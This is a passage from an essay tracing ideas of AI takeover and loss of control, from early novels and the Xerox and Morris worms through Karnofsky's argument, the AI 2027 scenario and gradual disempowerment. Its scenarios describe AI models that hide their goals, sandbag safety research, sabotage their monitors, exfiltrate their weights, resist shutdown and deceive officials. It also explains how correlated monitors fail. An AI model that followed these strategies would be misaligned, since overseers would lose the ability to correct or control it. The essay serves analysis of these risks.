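The politicians resist the longest. They finally approve a new computer to reorganise the administration, not realising from its wiring diagram that it will replace them. When they find out, none of them knows how to program it. Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament and votes from home. Computers put the best proposal first on the list, and people can buy an "automatic voter" that always votes for it. Anyone may switch off the device and choose the second proposal instead. People keep the full right to overrule the computers, but it is of little use to those who can't understand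 what they are voting on.

### The network fails

One day the network stops almost everywhere at once. The factories are undamaged, but they have no electricity, and the power stations have no computers to control them. Engineers start a few factories and power stations by hand, but the factories soon run out of raw materials, and then the power stations run out of spare parts. Most of the knowledge people need is stored in computers they can't turn on. Within a year, most of the world's population has died.

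The historian doesn't know the cause. A central computer may have accidentally cut off its own power, or the network may have borrowed the machines that controlled the electricity supply to deal with a smaller fault elsewhere. Many people blame the officials in charge of reorganisation, who had abolished every job except their own and could only abolish one another's. Rival groups may have fought over the central computers by sending signals through the network, in a war that lasted less than a second.

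With the machines off, the survivors can decide how much power to give them next time, a choice people in takeover stories rarely get. They decide to give the machines more. They suspect the officials, although nobody proves it, and conclude that people are too greedy and too likely to panic to be trusted with computers. The network had needed human technicians, which gave people some hold over it, but the survivors now automate computer repair. They then link about a hundred computers into a supercomputer that can build others.

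By the end of the book, supercomputers are working out whether to keep the human race. They might keep a few people, as people kept a few horses after the invention of the engine, or a larger number as insurance against another disaster. The historian also wonders "whether our society can afford mankind".

Alfvén's worldwide network is only partly decentralised. "A number of central computers" receive information from everywhere and send back instructions, and the quarrelling officials may have centralised the system further. This helps to explain why it fails all at once, since spreading a system over many machines doesn't protect it if they all rely on the same few. SAGE was probably sturdier, because its direction centres could take over part of one another's work. Alfvén never says how many computers the network contains, but the number makes little difference to the people who depend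 on it, because the machines work as one system.

People delegate power to the computers, and only the politicians seriously try to stop them. Without the disaster, the story would be close to what researchers now call gradual disempowerment. People can't take power back because they would starve, as the disaster shows, so Minsky's comparison with a food supply applies literally. After the rebuilding, a rebellion would be even less likely to succeed, since the computers no longer need human technicians and control the rebels' food.

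The historian insists that computers have no lust for power because they have never needed any. That seems plausible for most of the story, in which managers want larger profits, officials want larger departments, and the computers solve the problems they are given. Even the final calculation doesn't require a wish to harm anyone, because people taught the computers to avoid unnecessary expense and have by then become one.

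### Worms in the Xerox laboratory

By the late 1970s, small computers were ending the price advantage of large ones that Grosch's law describes, and a laboratory could put one on every desk. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Altos, each built for a single user, on a local network. At night many of them only ran memory tests. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe how they put these idle machines to work.

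A worm was a program divided into segments, each on a different computer. To find a new computer, a segment went through the network addresses in order and queried each machine. If one replied that it was idle, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a program over the network, which Altos could already do. The segment then supplied a copy of itself as the program. The segments also sent one another regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and selected one of the remaining segments to find a replacement.

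Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto had memory for only one program at a time, so a worm segment had the machine to itself. An Alto had to accept the worm's request to restart, so the worm didn't break in. A user could take the machine back at any time by restarting it. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for using an Alto's disk so that a worm couldn't damage anyone's files.

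They built several worms to test the idea. One put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they chose, even if one of its computers had failed. A third split the work of drawing animations among machines. The most practical one loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines to find which pairs had trouble exchanging data.

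One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way to another machine, so that every new segment crashed as it started. The worm still had fewer working segments than planned, so it kept trying more machines. Nobody could tell which computers the surviving segments were on, and some of the possible ones were in locked rooms.

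Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this. They used a separate program to send every segment a command over the network to stop, whatever it was doing. The worm stopped at once, but 100 machines around the building were already dead. Shoch and Hupp later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large.

Disconnecting part of the network might have made things worse. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments, one at each end of a cable. If someone breaks the connection between them, each segment treats the other as lost and replaces it. There are then two worms, and both keep running when the connection returns.

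In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper had already travelled over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version copied itself, and another program, Reaper, deleted the copies. But the Xerox worm is one of the first well-documented cases of a program spreading over a network in a way its makers didn't intend. Shoch and Hupp quote John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which nobody can kill a program called a "tapeworm" without destroying the whole network.

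### Why one switch was no longer enough

Someone can stop a program that runs on one computer by turning that computer off. To stop a program that replaces its missing segments, people must remove every segment at about the same time or keep any remaining segments from finding new machines.

Suppose a team has a 95 percent chance of finding and clearing any one affected computer. The program can spread again from any computer the team misses, so the team has to clear them all. The chance of doing that is about 60 percent with ten computers (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 0.6 percent with 100.

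Shoch and Hupp didn't have to search the building to stop the worm because their message reached every segment, and they had programmed each segment to shut down when it received the message. Anyone who wanted a program to survive would leave out that instruction, and an AI agent that copied itself off its owner's hardware might do the same.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT on 2 November 1988. The worm had no stop command and did not check whether machines were idle. It entered them through flaws in widely used software, including a mail program, and by guessing passwords. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) suggests that the Xerox papers may have inspired it and supplied the word "worm".

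The worm did not delete files, and Morris seems to have meant it to spread unnoticed. A new copy checked whether the machine already had one, and if so, one of them would normally shut down. But administrators could have kept the worm out by faking the answer, so Morris made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. This was far too many, and copies accumulated until the machines could hardly do anything else. Restarting a computer removed them, but neighbouring machines soon infected it again. Some organisations disconnected from the internet for protection, but then could not receive emails explaining the fix. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and sent out repairs, and most of the disruption ended within a few days.

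The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with this figure. Someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10 percent of them. Nobody could check afterwards, because restarting the machines had destroyed the evidence.

Neither worm was intelligent or had a goal that people stood in the way of. The Xerox worm got out of control because of a copying error, and the 1988 worm because of a badly chosen number. People can therefore lose control of a program for a while without anything resembling a takeover.

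### P-1 and Skynet

Novelists had started to combine programs like these with the older idea of a thinking machine. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), which Shoch and Hupp recommend to their readers, a Canadian student writes a program that breaks into computers over telephone lines. He designs it to look for more memory and avoid detection, which gives it something like hunger and fear. When he tries to kill it, it stops responding, so he assumes he has succeeded. By the time it sends him a message three years later, it has learned English and spread to most of the large computers in the United States.

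Ryan's P-1 has no central machine. Being spread across thousands of computers has kept it alive, but those computers belong to other people, who could discover the program or turn the machines off. P-1 therefore gets its creator to develop a new kind of memory, large enough to hold the whole program in one place.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes the enemy, Skynet, as a system of "defense network computers" that people had connected to everything and trusted to run it all. Skynet is networked, but it is still a military system with defences that an army can break through, as the soldier's side has just done. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them.

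By *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet has no central computer to switch off. A computer virus is disabling networks around the world, and the armed forces give Skynet control of their systems so that it can destroy the virus. The virus turns out to be Skynet itself. The heroes travel to a bunker inside a mountain to blow up what they believe is its central computer, but find only a Cold War shelter full of obsolete equipment.

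Skynet, running on ordinary computers everywhere, then starts a nuclear war. That is a strange choice, because the bombs would destroy many of those computers, along with the power stations and cables they need. Alfvén's network had no single off switch either, but it stopped working when the electricity failed.

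## Copies at work in Karnofsky's arithmetic and the AI 2027 scenario

P-1 and the Xerox worm had to take over computers one at a time. The developer of a current AI model can run hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as training ends, because the hardware used to train the model is enough to run that many. A company that trained a model as capable as a person would therefore immediately have a large workforce.

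### How many copies the training hardware can run

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, a model with N weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Training takes the same 2N operations per token, plus about 4N more to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

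If the developer then runs the model on the same hardware for the same length of time, it can produce 6ND ÷ 2N, or 3D, tokens. The number of weights, N, cancels out because a larger model takes more computation to run but also needed more hardware to train.

Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and training takes 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same hardware can produce 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, the hardware can run about 520,000 copies at once. Lin's browser-writing swarms at Cursor mostly peaked at several hundred agents, a tiny fraction of that number.

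The estimate is rough. Chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time than during training, when they process long stretches of text at once. Each copy also needs memory for its own task, and an agent usually reads much more than it writes. These factors could make the true number of copies several times smaller. But developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of practical tasks, and the extra hardware this requires could later run more copies.

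The formula also assumes that the developer has no other use for its chips, although it needs some of them to serve customers and run experiments. And it counts copies whether or not they do useful work, but running half a million copies of a model that can't finish a project doesn't make the model able to finish one.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used similar arithmetic in 2022 to argue that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagined a model that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. A report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave him figures of about 10³⁰ operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. The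 training hardware could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky's total is about 2,000 times as much work as 520,000 copies could do in 100 days. The gap comes from the amount of training his figures imply. At 10 tokens a second, the model would have learned from about 33 quadrillion tokens, far more text than the public web contains. His total therefore looks high for a model trained mainly on human writing, though a model could get much of its training from practice instead. Karnofsky also treated his total as a starting point, because the copies could find ways to run on less hardware and earn money to rent more.

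A reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget renting hardware for training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid that much for a gamble would probably pay as much again once it succeeded.

Karnofsky's argument assumes only a very large number of AI systems with the skills of ordinary experts, working together, whereas Good's assumed a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person. Karnofsky compared these systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He deliberately set aside why AI systems would want to do this and asked only whether they could.

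In his main version, people create most of the copies because it is profitable. The copies mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to take over, as people under an unpopular government may do before a revolution. They then need somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off. They might use persuasion, payment or blackmail to get people to rent property and servers for them, or they might break into their owner's systems and appear to still be doing their normal work. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

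This is the weakest part of the argument. A large population of copies uses a lot of electricity and expensive chips, which somebody has to pay for. The copies would also have to hide their purpose from many people for a long time, though not their existence, since a company that rents servers to trade shares looks much the same whether a person or a model runs it.

Using fewer copies wouldn't necessarily make people safer. If people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any copy that escaped. A single copy could break into a few servers, make some money and rent more.

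Karnofsky also considered whether AI systems owned by many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He thought they wouldn't if they preferred to cooperate against people. His argument therefore depends less on the exact number of copies than on whether they would act together.

### A company inside a company

*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, described month by month what such a workforce might do. Lifland said in an interview on AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a concrete scenario lets other people point to the parts they think would or wouldn't happen. The scenario has two endings. People lose control in the one where the United States keeps racing against China, and keep control in the one where it slows down.

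In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think roughly 50 times as fast as people, so each copy does about a year of thinking in a week. In November there are 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share a memory.

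Copies and speed are partly interchangeable, since the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Agent-4's 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 15 million copies would at human speed. In June, OpenBrain needs only 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, so its full computing power could run about 4 million. It uses four times as much computing power for experiments as for running the copies, because they produce ideas much faster than it can test them.

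Agent-3's huge workforce therefore makes research on better training methods only four times as fast. Agent-4's makes it 50 times as fast, partly because Agent-4 is better at choosing which experiments to run. The number of workers matters less than whether they do the work that was holding up progress. Naam's objection, that a million agents would bring speed but rapidly shrinking gains on hard problems, applies more to Agent-3 than to Agent-4.

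Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute. They wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, the copies often reply that they tested it three weeks ago. OpenBrain's staff become like a board of directors, formally in charge of a business they see mostly through its reports.

### From research assistant to trusted adviser

Agent-4 has goals of its own and hides them. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's computer security and has it design Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

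The older Agent-3 finds evidence of this. When it adds random noise to Agent-4's workings, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research, as if it had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its task has nothing to do with them. With the evidence inconclusive and a Chinese company only two months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

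Agent-5 then gives the committee the evidence the committee hopes to see, along with plans for better power stations, profitable products and a victory over China. The committee gives it more freedom. Senior politicians and generals start talking to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI persuades the Chinese of the same about America. Both countries let their AIs direct new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

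*AI 2027* describes ordinary lobbying and office politics. According to the scenario, the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at them as a typical corporate lobbyist, which makes the later steps fairly easy to believe. Each official who gives Agent-5 more authority gets something useful in return, as the users of Asimov's Machines did.

The earlier steps are more doubtful. Agent-4 can hide its plans largely because OpenBrain has switched its models from reasoning in written English to reasoning in long lists of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 accepts that if the AIs doing the research still thought mostly in honest English, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

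In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish but which Agent-5 and its Chinese rival have designed to serve themselves. The deal resembles the merger of Colossus and Guardian, but it gives the machines a reason to trust each other. They install Consensus-1 in stages on both sides, so a side that cheats when the installation is 30 percent complete has to fight that 30 percent of its own computers as well as all of its enemy's.

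This works only if the two AIs can build a successor that reliably keeps an agreement. People in the scenario never learn to do that with their own AIs, so they can't make an equally secure deal. In mid-2030, after several months of building factories around the remaining human areas, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

### Where Agent-5 runs and why it stays in power

Agent-5 has no need to escape. Its copies run in OpenBrain's data centres, with separate groups on secure computers for secret government work. A note to *AI 2027* explains that the AI breaks out in many earlier takeover stories, but that it would probably lose more than it gained by doing so, since someone would eventually notice. By staying, it gets more computing power and a say in the design of its successor. A missile strike on the computers that run Agent-5 would be of little use, because they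 belong to the people it is deceiving.

In the AI 2027 scenario, people can still take back power until the end of 2027 by shutting the AIs down, so Agent-5 considers an open coup and rejects it. By mid-2028, it has completely sabotaged the system that monitors it, and the officials who could shut it down almost always follow its advice. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight. Each week without a betrayal makes people trust them more, although an AI waiting for a better moment would behave the same way.

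Agent-4's goals are a mixture of habits that training happened to reward, such as finishing tasks, advancing AI research and gaining influence. It gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Wiener worried that people would put the wrong purpose into a machine. OpenBrain writes down roughly the right purpose, but training gives the AI a different one. Rivalry with China is also a major reason that development continues. In October 2027 the committee keeps Agent-4 running partly because China is so close behind, and in November the President turns down a Chinese offer of a pause because America is winning.

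### The scenario's forecasts and the record so far

By early 2026, AI progress looked slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. On a test of fixing software bugs, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, compared with 85 percent in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI agents had held up.

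In the scenario, at the end of 2026 the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion and earning at a rate of $55 billion a year, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. The group warned that even these figures probably wouldn't settle whether AI would begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027.

Its forecasts then moved closer to the scenario again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase.

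In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, putting it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In *AI 2027*, this happens in August of that year.

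The change shows how much depends on one number. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and the estimate covers only one company. The group's own model had also badly underestimated the pace. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had made the same mistake over the previous 18 months.

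The political half of the scenario may be less reliable than the technical half. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, came true, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The race ending depends on a committee vote, a rejected Chinese offer to slow down and a treaty.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the AI Futures Project has since found that the leading company was really two months ahead at most. If the lead stays that small, several companies will have large populations of copies at about the same time.

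### One actor or hundreds of thousands

When OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027* talk about what "Agent-4" thinks, they mean all its copies together. *AI 2027* defends this usage in a note. The copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation, so they have fewer factions. A single copy also doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly during the work, but the group as a whole tries to survive and grow, much as companies outlive their employees.

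Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best few models, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. In 1962, Good had thought that closely linked machines might count as either one or several.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical interests, though. Two copies of a programming model may compete for the same chips if each wants to finish its own task, but they will share them if both want the company's research to succeed. Whether they compete depends on whether the goal refers to the copy itself or to an outcome that all the copies can help bring about. The agents that Lin organised as equals had the same weights, but some still held on to a shared file for so long that the others couldn't work.

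In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on projects that require a thousand copies to work together, and scores them on the joint result. This is a sensible way to get useful teamwork, but it could also produce copies that put the team's success ahead of their instructions. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages without permission, so copies can already cooperate in ways their developer doesn't want, at least on a single job.

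People can also use the copies' separateness to check their answers. OpenBrain's safety team gives Agent-3 an experiment, erases its memory, and gives it the same experiment with a different stated purpose. If the answers differ, a weaker model reports the difference to a human. Human conspirators would be much harder to question this way, because nobody can erase their memory of what they agreed.

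But cutting off communication may not be enough. Copies with the same goal and similar information can reach the same plan independently, as Asimov's Machines could. They can also make the same mistake without any plan. Suppose each of ten monitors has a 50 percent chance of missing a piece of sabotage. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. If they are copies with the same blind spot, it is still 50 percent. This is a problem for anyone who relies on copies to check one another, whether or not the copies count as one actor.

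Different models have less in common than copies of one model do. A reader suggested to Karnofsky that even a small difference in goals could stop two powerful AIs from cooperating. Karnofsky agreed that it wasn't clear whether such AIs would cooperate, but thought it was reasonably likely if developers had trained them by similar methods.

### A single ruler or several rivals

If one population of copies did win, it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses the word for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A world government could be a singleton, and so could one AI or a million copies that always agree. A singleton therefore doesn't need a central computer. Consensus-1, for example, runs on chips all over the world.

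Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also chose a single AI for the story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company creates Sable, which runs on a huge number of chips but, like Colossus, has one set of aims. Sable secretly gets copies of itself out of the company, finds money and human helpers online, and later releases an engineered disease. Unlike with Colossus, destroying the building where Sable began would not stop it, because its copies run elsewhere.

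The main argument for a single winner is that a small lead could be decisive when progress is fast. If AI makes research 50 times as fast, a company that is one month ahead has a lead equal to about four years of research at the old pace. Its AI might then be able to stop every rival before any caught up. Bostrom thought a single winner was much more likely if the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks than if it took decades.

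A lead can also disappear quickly, because a model's weights can be copied. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in under two hours. Computing power is harder to steal, but no one company has most of it. OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's total in August 2027, and all American companies together have 70 percent.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, retells *AI 2027* with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. It also changes how Agent-4 reacts when people discover its real goals. In the slowdown ending of the original, OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off. Kokotajlo now calls that a flaw, because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when it would probably have resisted.

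In Veld's version, Agent-4 expects to be caught and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It makes an alliance with the leading Chinese model, which also has hidden goals. After the American government shuts it down, Agent-4 releases its own weights on the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American power. It tells them they can switch it off whenever they like. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, India and Brazil, and many of them put it in charge of weapons.

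By December 2027, Agent-4 and the Chinese model think they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and Elara-3, an American AI that actually serves its makers, is about to overtake them. They threaten a war with conventional and biological weapons, then offer a bargain in which the Chinese model gets half of outer space, Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each, and people keep the Earth. To enforce the deal until a trusted AI can be built to do so, governments have to turn off about 90 percent of the world's AI chips.

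Veld assumes that Agent-4's copies stay loyal to one another while they work for a dozen different governments, some of them enemies. That is a much stronger assumption than that copies would cooperate inside one company. Each government would give its copies different information and orders, and would try to retrain them. Veld answers that Agent-4 has become very good at protecting its goals from retraining. If this protection failed in even a few countries, the governments there might learn what the other copies were planning.

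People fare better in the three-way contest than in the two-way contest in *AI 2027* because Elara-3 bargains for them, not because there are more competitors. Both sides in *AI 2027* bargain only for themselves. Veld thinks that having more companies raises both the chance that at least one builds an AI that serves people and the chance that at least one builds an AI that doesn't. An honest AI benefits from human support and from having a true account to give, while a dishonest one can break laws, act without permission and threaten harm.

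Even then, people do well only if the AI that represents them is honest. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, while the Chinese model and Agent-4 tell their governments only about the arms treaty. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's rulers, whose own AI had secretly agreed to the deal.

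## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control without a takeover

In *AI 2027*, officials give Agent-5 most of its power because they find it useful, but Agent-5 also has a secret plan. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future in much the same way even if no AI system had a plan.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why governments, companies and other institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people can make some demands directly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. A government that wants taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

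If AI systems replace human workers, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less to withhold from an institution that treats them badly. AI would also strengthen existing bad incentives. For example, a company that profits when its customers can't stop scrolling would get better at keeping them there. Economies, cultures and governments influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one would spread to the others. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to feed themselves.

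David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its users asked.

### A port without dockworkers

Suppose a port company employs 5,000 people at an average of $80,000 a year, or $400 million in all. It pays them because it can't unload ships without them. The workers can close the port by striking, and the city's shops stock what these workers want to buy. Then a rival port installs automatic cranes and an AI system to schedule them, and starts to win customers. The company installs the same technology. It keeps only 250 workers and gives the rest generous redundancy payments.

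A strike by the remaining staff would cause the company only minor trouble. The company now spends most of its money on electricity, chips and crane parts, often from other automated firms, so fewer businesses depend on what the city's people want. The local college drops its course for crane drivers because nobody will hire the graduates. Kulveit and colleagues expect such cuts to begin early, because training people looks like a poor investment once employers expect machines to replace them.

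The former dockworkers still read, watch videos and talk to friends, but AI systems produce a growing share of what they read and watch, and some of their friends are AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as evolving, with habits and beliefs spreading if people copy them. In the past, a community that adopted a very harmful belief might stop working or raising children, and the belief would die out with it. But an automated port runs equally well whether the city's people are well informed or spend fourteen hours a day watching videos. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, calls this a great point in his otherwise critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

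Automation also changes where the government's revenue comes from. The dockworkers used to pay $120 million a year in income tax, at a rate of 30 percent, and the company paid 25 percent of its $100 million profit, or $25 million. The workers therefore supplied about 83 percent of the government's revenue from the port. If profit rises to $600 million after automation, the company pays $150 million and the remaining staff pay $6 million, or about 4 percent of the total. The government collects slightly more than before but has much less reason to care what dockworkers think.

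Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of taxes and tend to give their citizens less say in government. Even a rentier state needs soldiers and police, who have sometimes ended a regime by refusing to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check too. The dockworkers can still vote, but they may rely on AI systems to explain laws that other AI systems drafted.

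Each loss makes the others worse. The dockworkers' union funded election campaigns from its members' dues, so the workers lose political influence along with their jobs. The company can spend some of its extra profit on lobbying for looser rules and on news and entertainment that present automation as progress. Looser rules bring more automation, and voters who have heard mostly good things about automation elect politicians who support it. Normally one institution can correct another, as when voters tax a monopoly or strikers force a government to change course. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all these corrections at once.

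### Earlier accounts of the drift

The experts in Darrach's 1970 article had expected officials to hand over their work piece by piece, as the managers do in Alfvén's story. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a bleaker version to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He quoted a passage in which people drift into depending on machines until nobody understands the decisions that keep society running. By then people can't switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

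Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and only later learned that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer. Kaczynski had also considered the case where people kept control of the machines, and expected power to go to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work.

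*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how the drift might happen. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A police department can use it to find out how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but reducing actual crime is harder because some crimes never appear in the figures. The easiest way to improve the figures may be to discourage people from reporting crimes.

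Companies could pursue profit in the same way, and politicians could pursue approval. Christiano expects people to notice these problems and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people, who delegate them to machines as well. Many people get richer in the meantime, so they may never agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

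*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a loss of control caused mainly by competition. Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that automate most make deals fastest. They begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Their directors can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely keep it happy. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

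Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another, and banks either automate or lose their business to something faster. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, shutting down one AI system or company would leave the others under the same pressure. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind.

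### From slow dependence to sudden failure

Christiano also described a sudden ending, "going out with a bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because performing well in tests helps a system gain it. At first such systems would gain more by being useful than by causing trouble. That would change once people depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then start a chain of failures, and the systems that seek influence would stop cooperating.

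Slow and sudden loss of control therefore begin in much the same way, with people growing dependent on AI. In the sudden version, AI systems are also waiting to exploit that dependence.

Stix and colleagues call a similar condition a "state of vulnerability". AI systems in this state have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control, but nothing has gone wrong yet. Either an AI system with bad goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger the loss, so perfectly obedient AI would not remove the danger. They think economic and strategic pressure will probably push society into this state, and that society would then have to prevent a trigger for as long as the state lasted.

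Even rare malfunctions add up. Suppose a country gives dangerous permissions to 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious malfunction each year. If the malfunctions are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent a year and 63 percent over ten years. Human supervisors help only if they have real discretion. In one of Critch's war stories, two countries assign people to monitor their warning systems but order them to retaliate against any attack the systems report. A false alarm kills everyone, just as in the version without supervisors.

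Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. The port's scheduling system, for instance, has to move cranes but doesn't need to sign contracts or change its own security settings. This advice is sound and easier to follow than a general ban on automation. But a system can still gradually gain more permissions than it needs if each one looks reasonable when someone grants it.

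Christiano's more recent warning is much more urgent. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

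In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year at around 10 percent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

This forecast is closer to the sudden scenario from 2019 than to the slow one. Christiano had mostly imagined AI systems spread throughout the economy, but noted that with very fast progress the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. He now thinks such progress is likely enough to plan for. Three years is a short time for governments and companies to stop needing people, and replacing the cranes at some ports would take longer. His numbers are personal judgements rather than calculations. But if he is right about the pace, a sudden takeover could come before gradual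 disempowerment has gone very far.

### Can the owners keep control?

The dockworkers have lost their wages, but somebody still owns the port. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income must go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, their owners could keep making more copies until wages barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, some people at the port gain power over others, which is bad for the dockworkers but doesn't disempower humanity.

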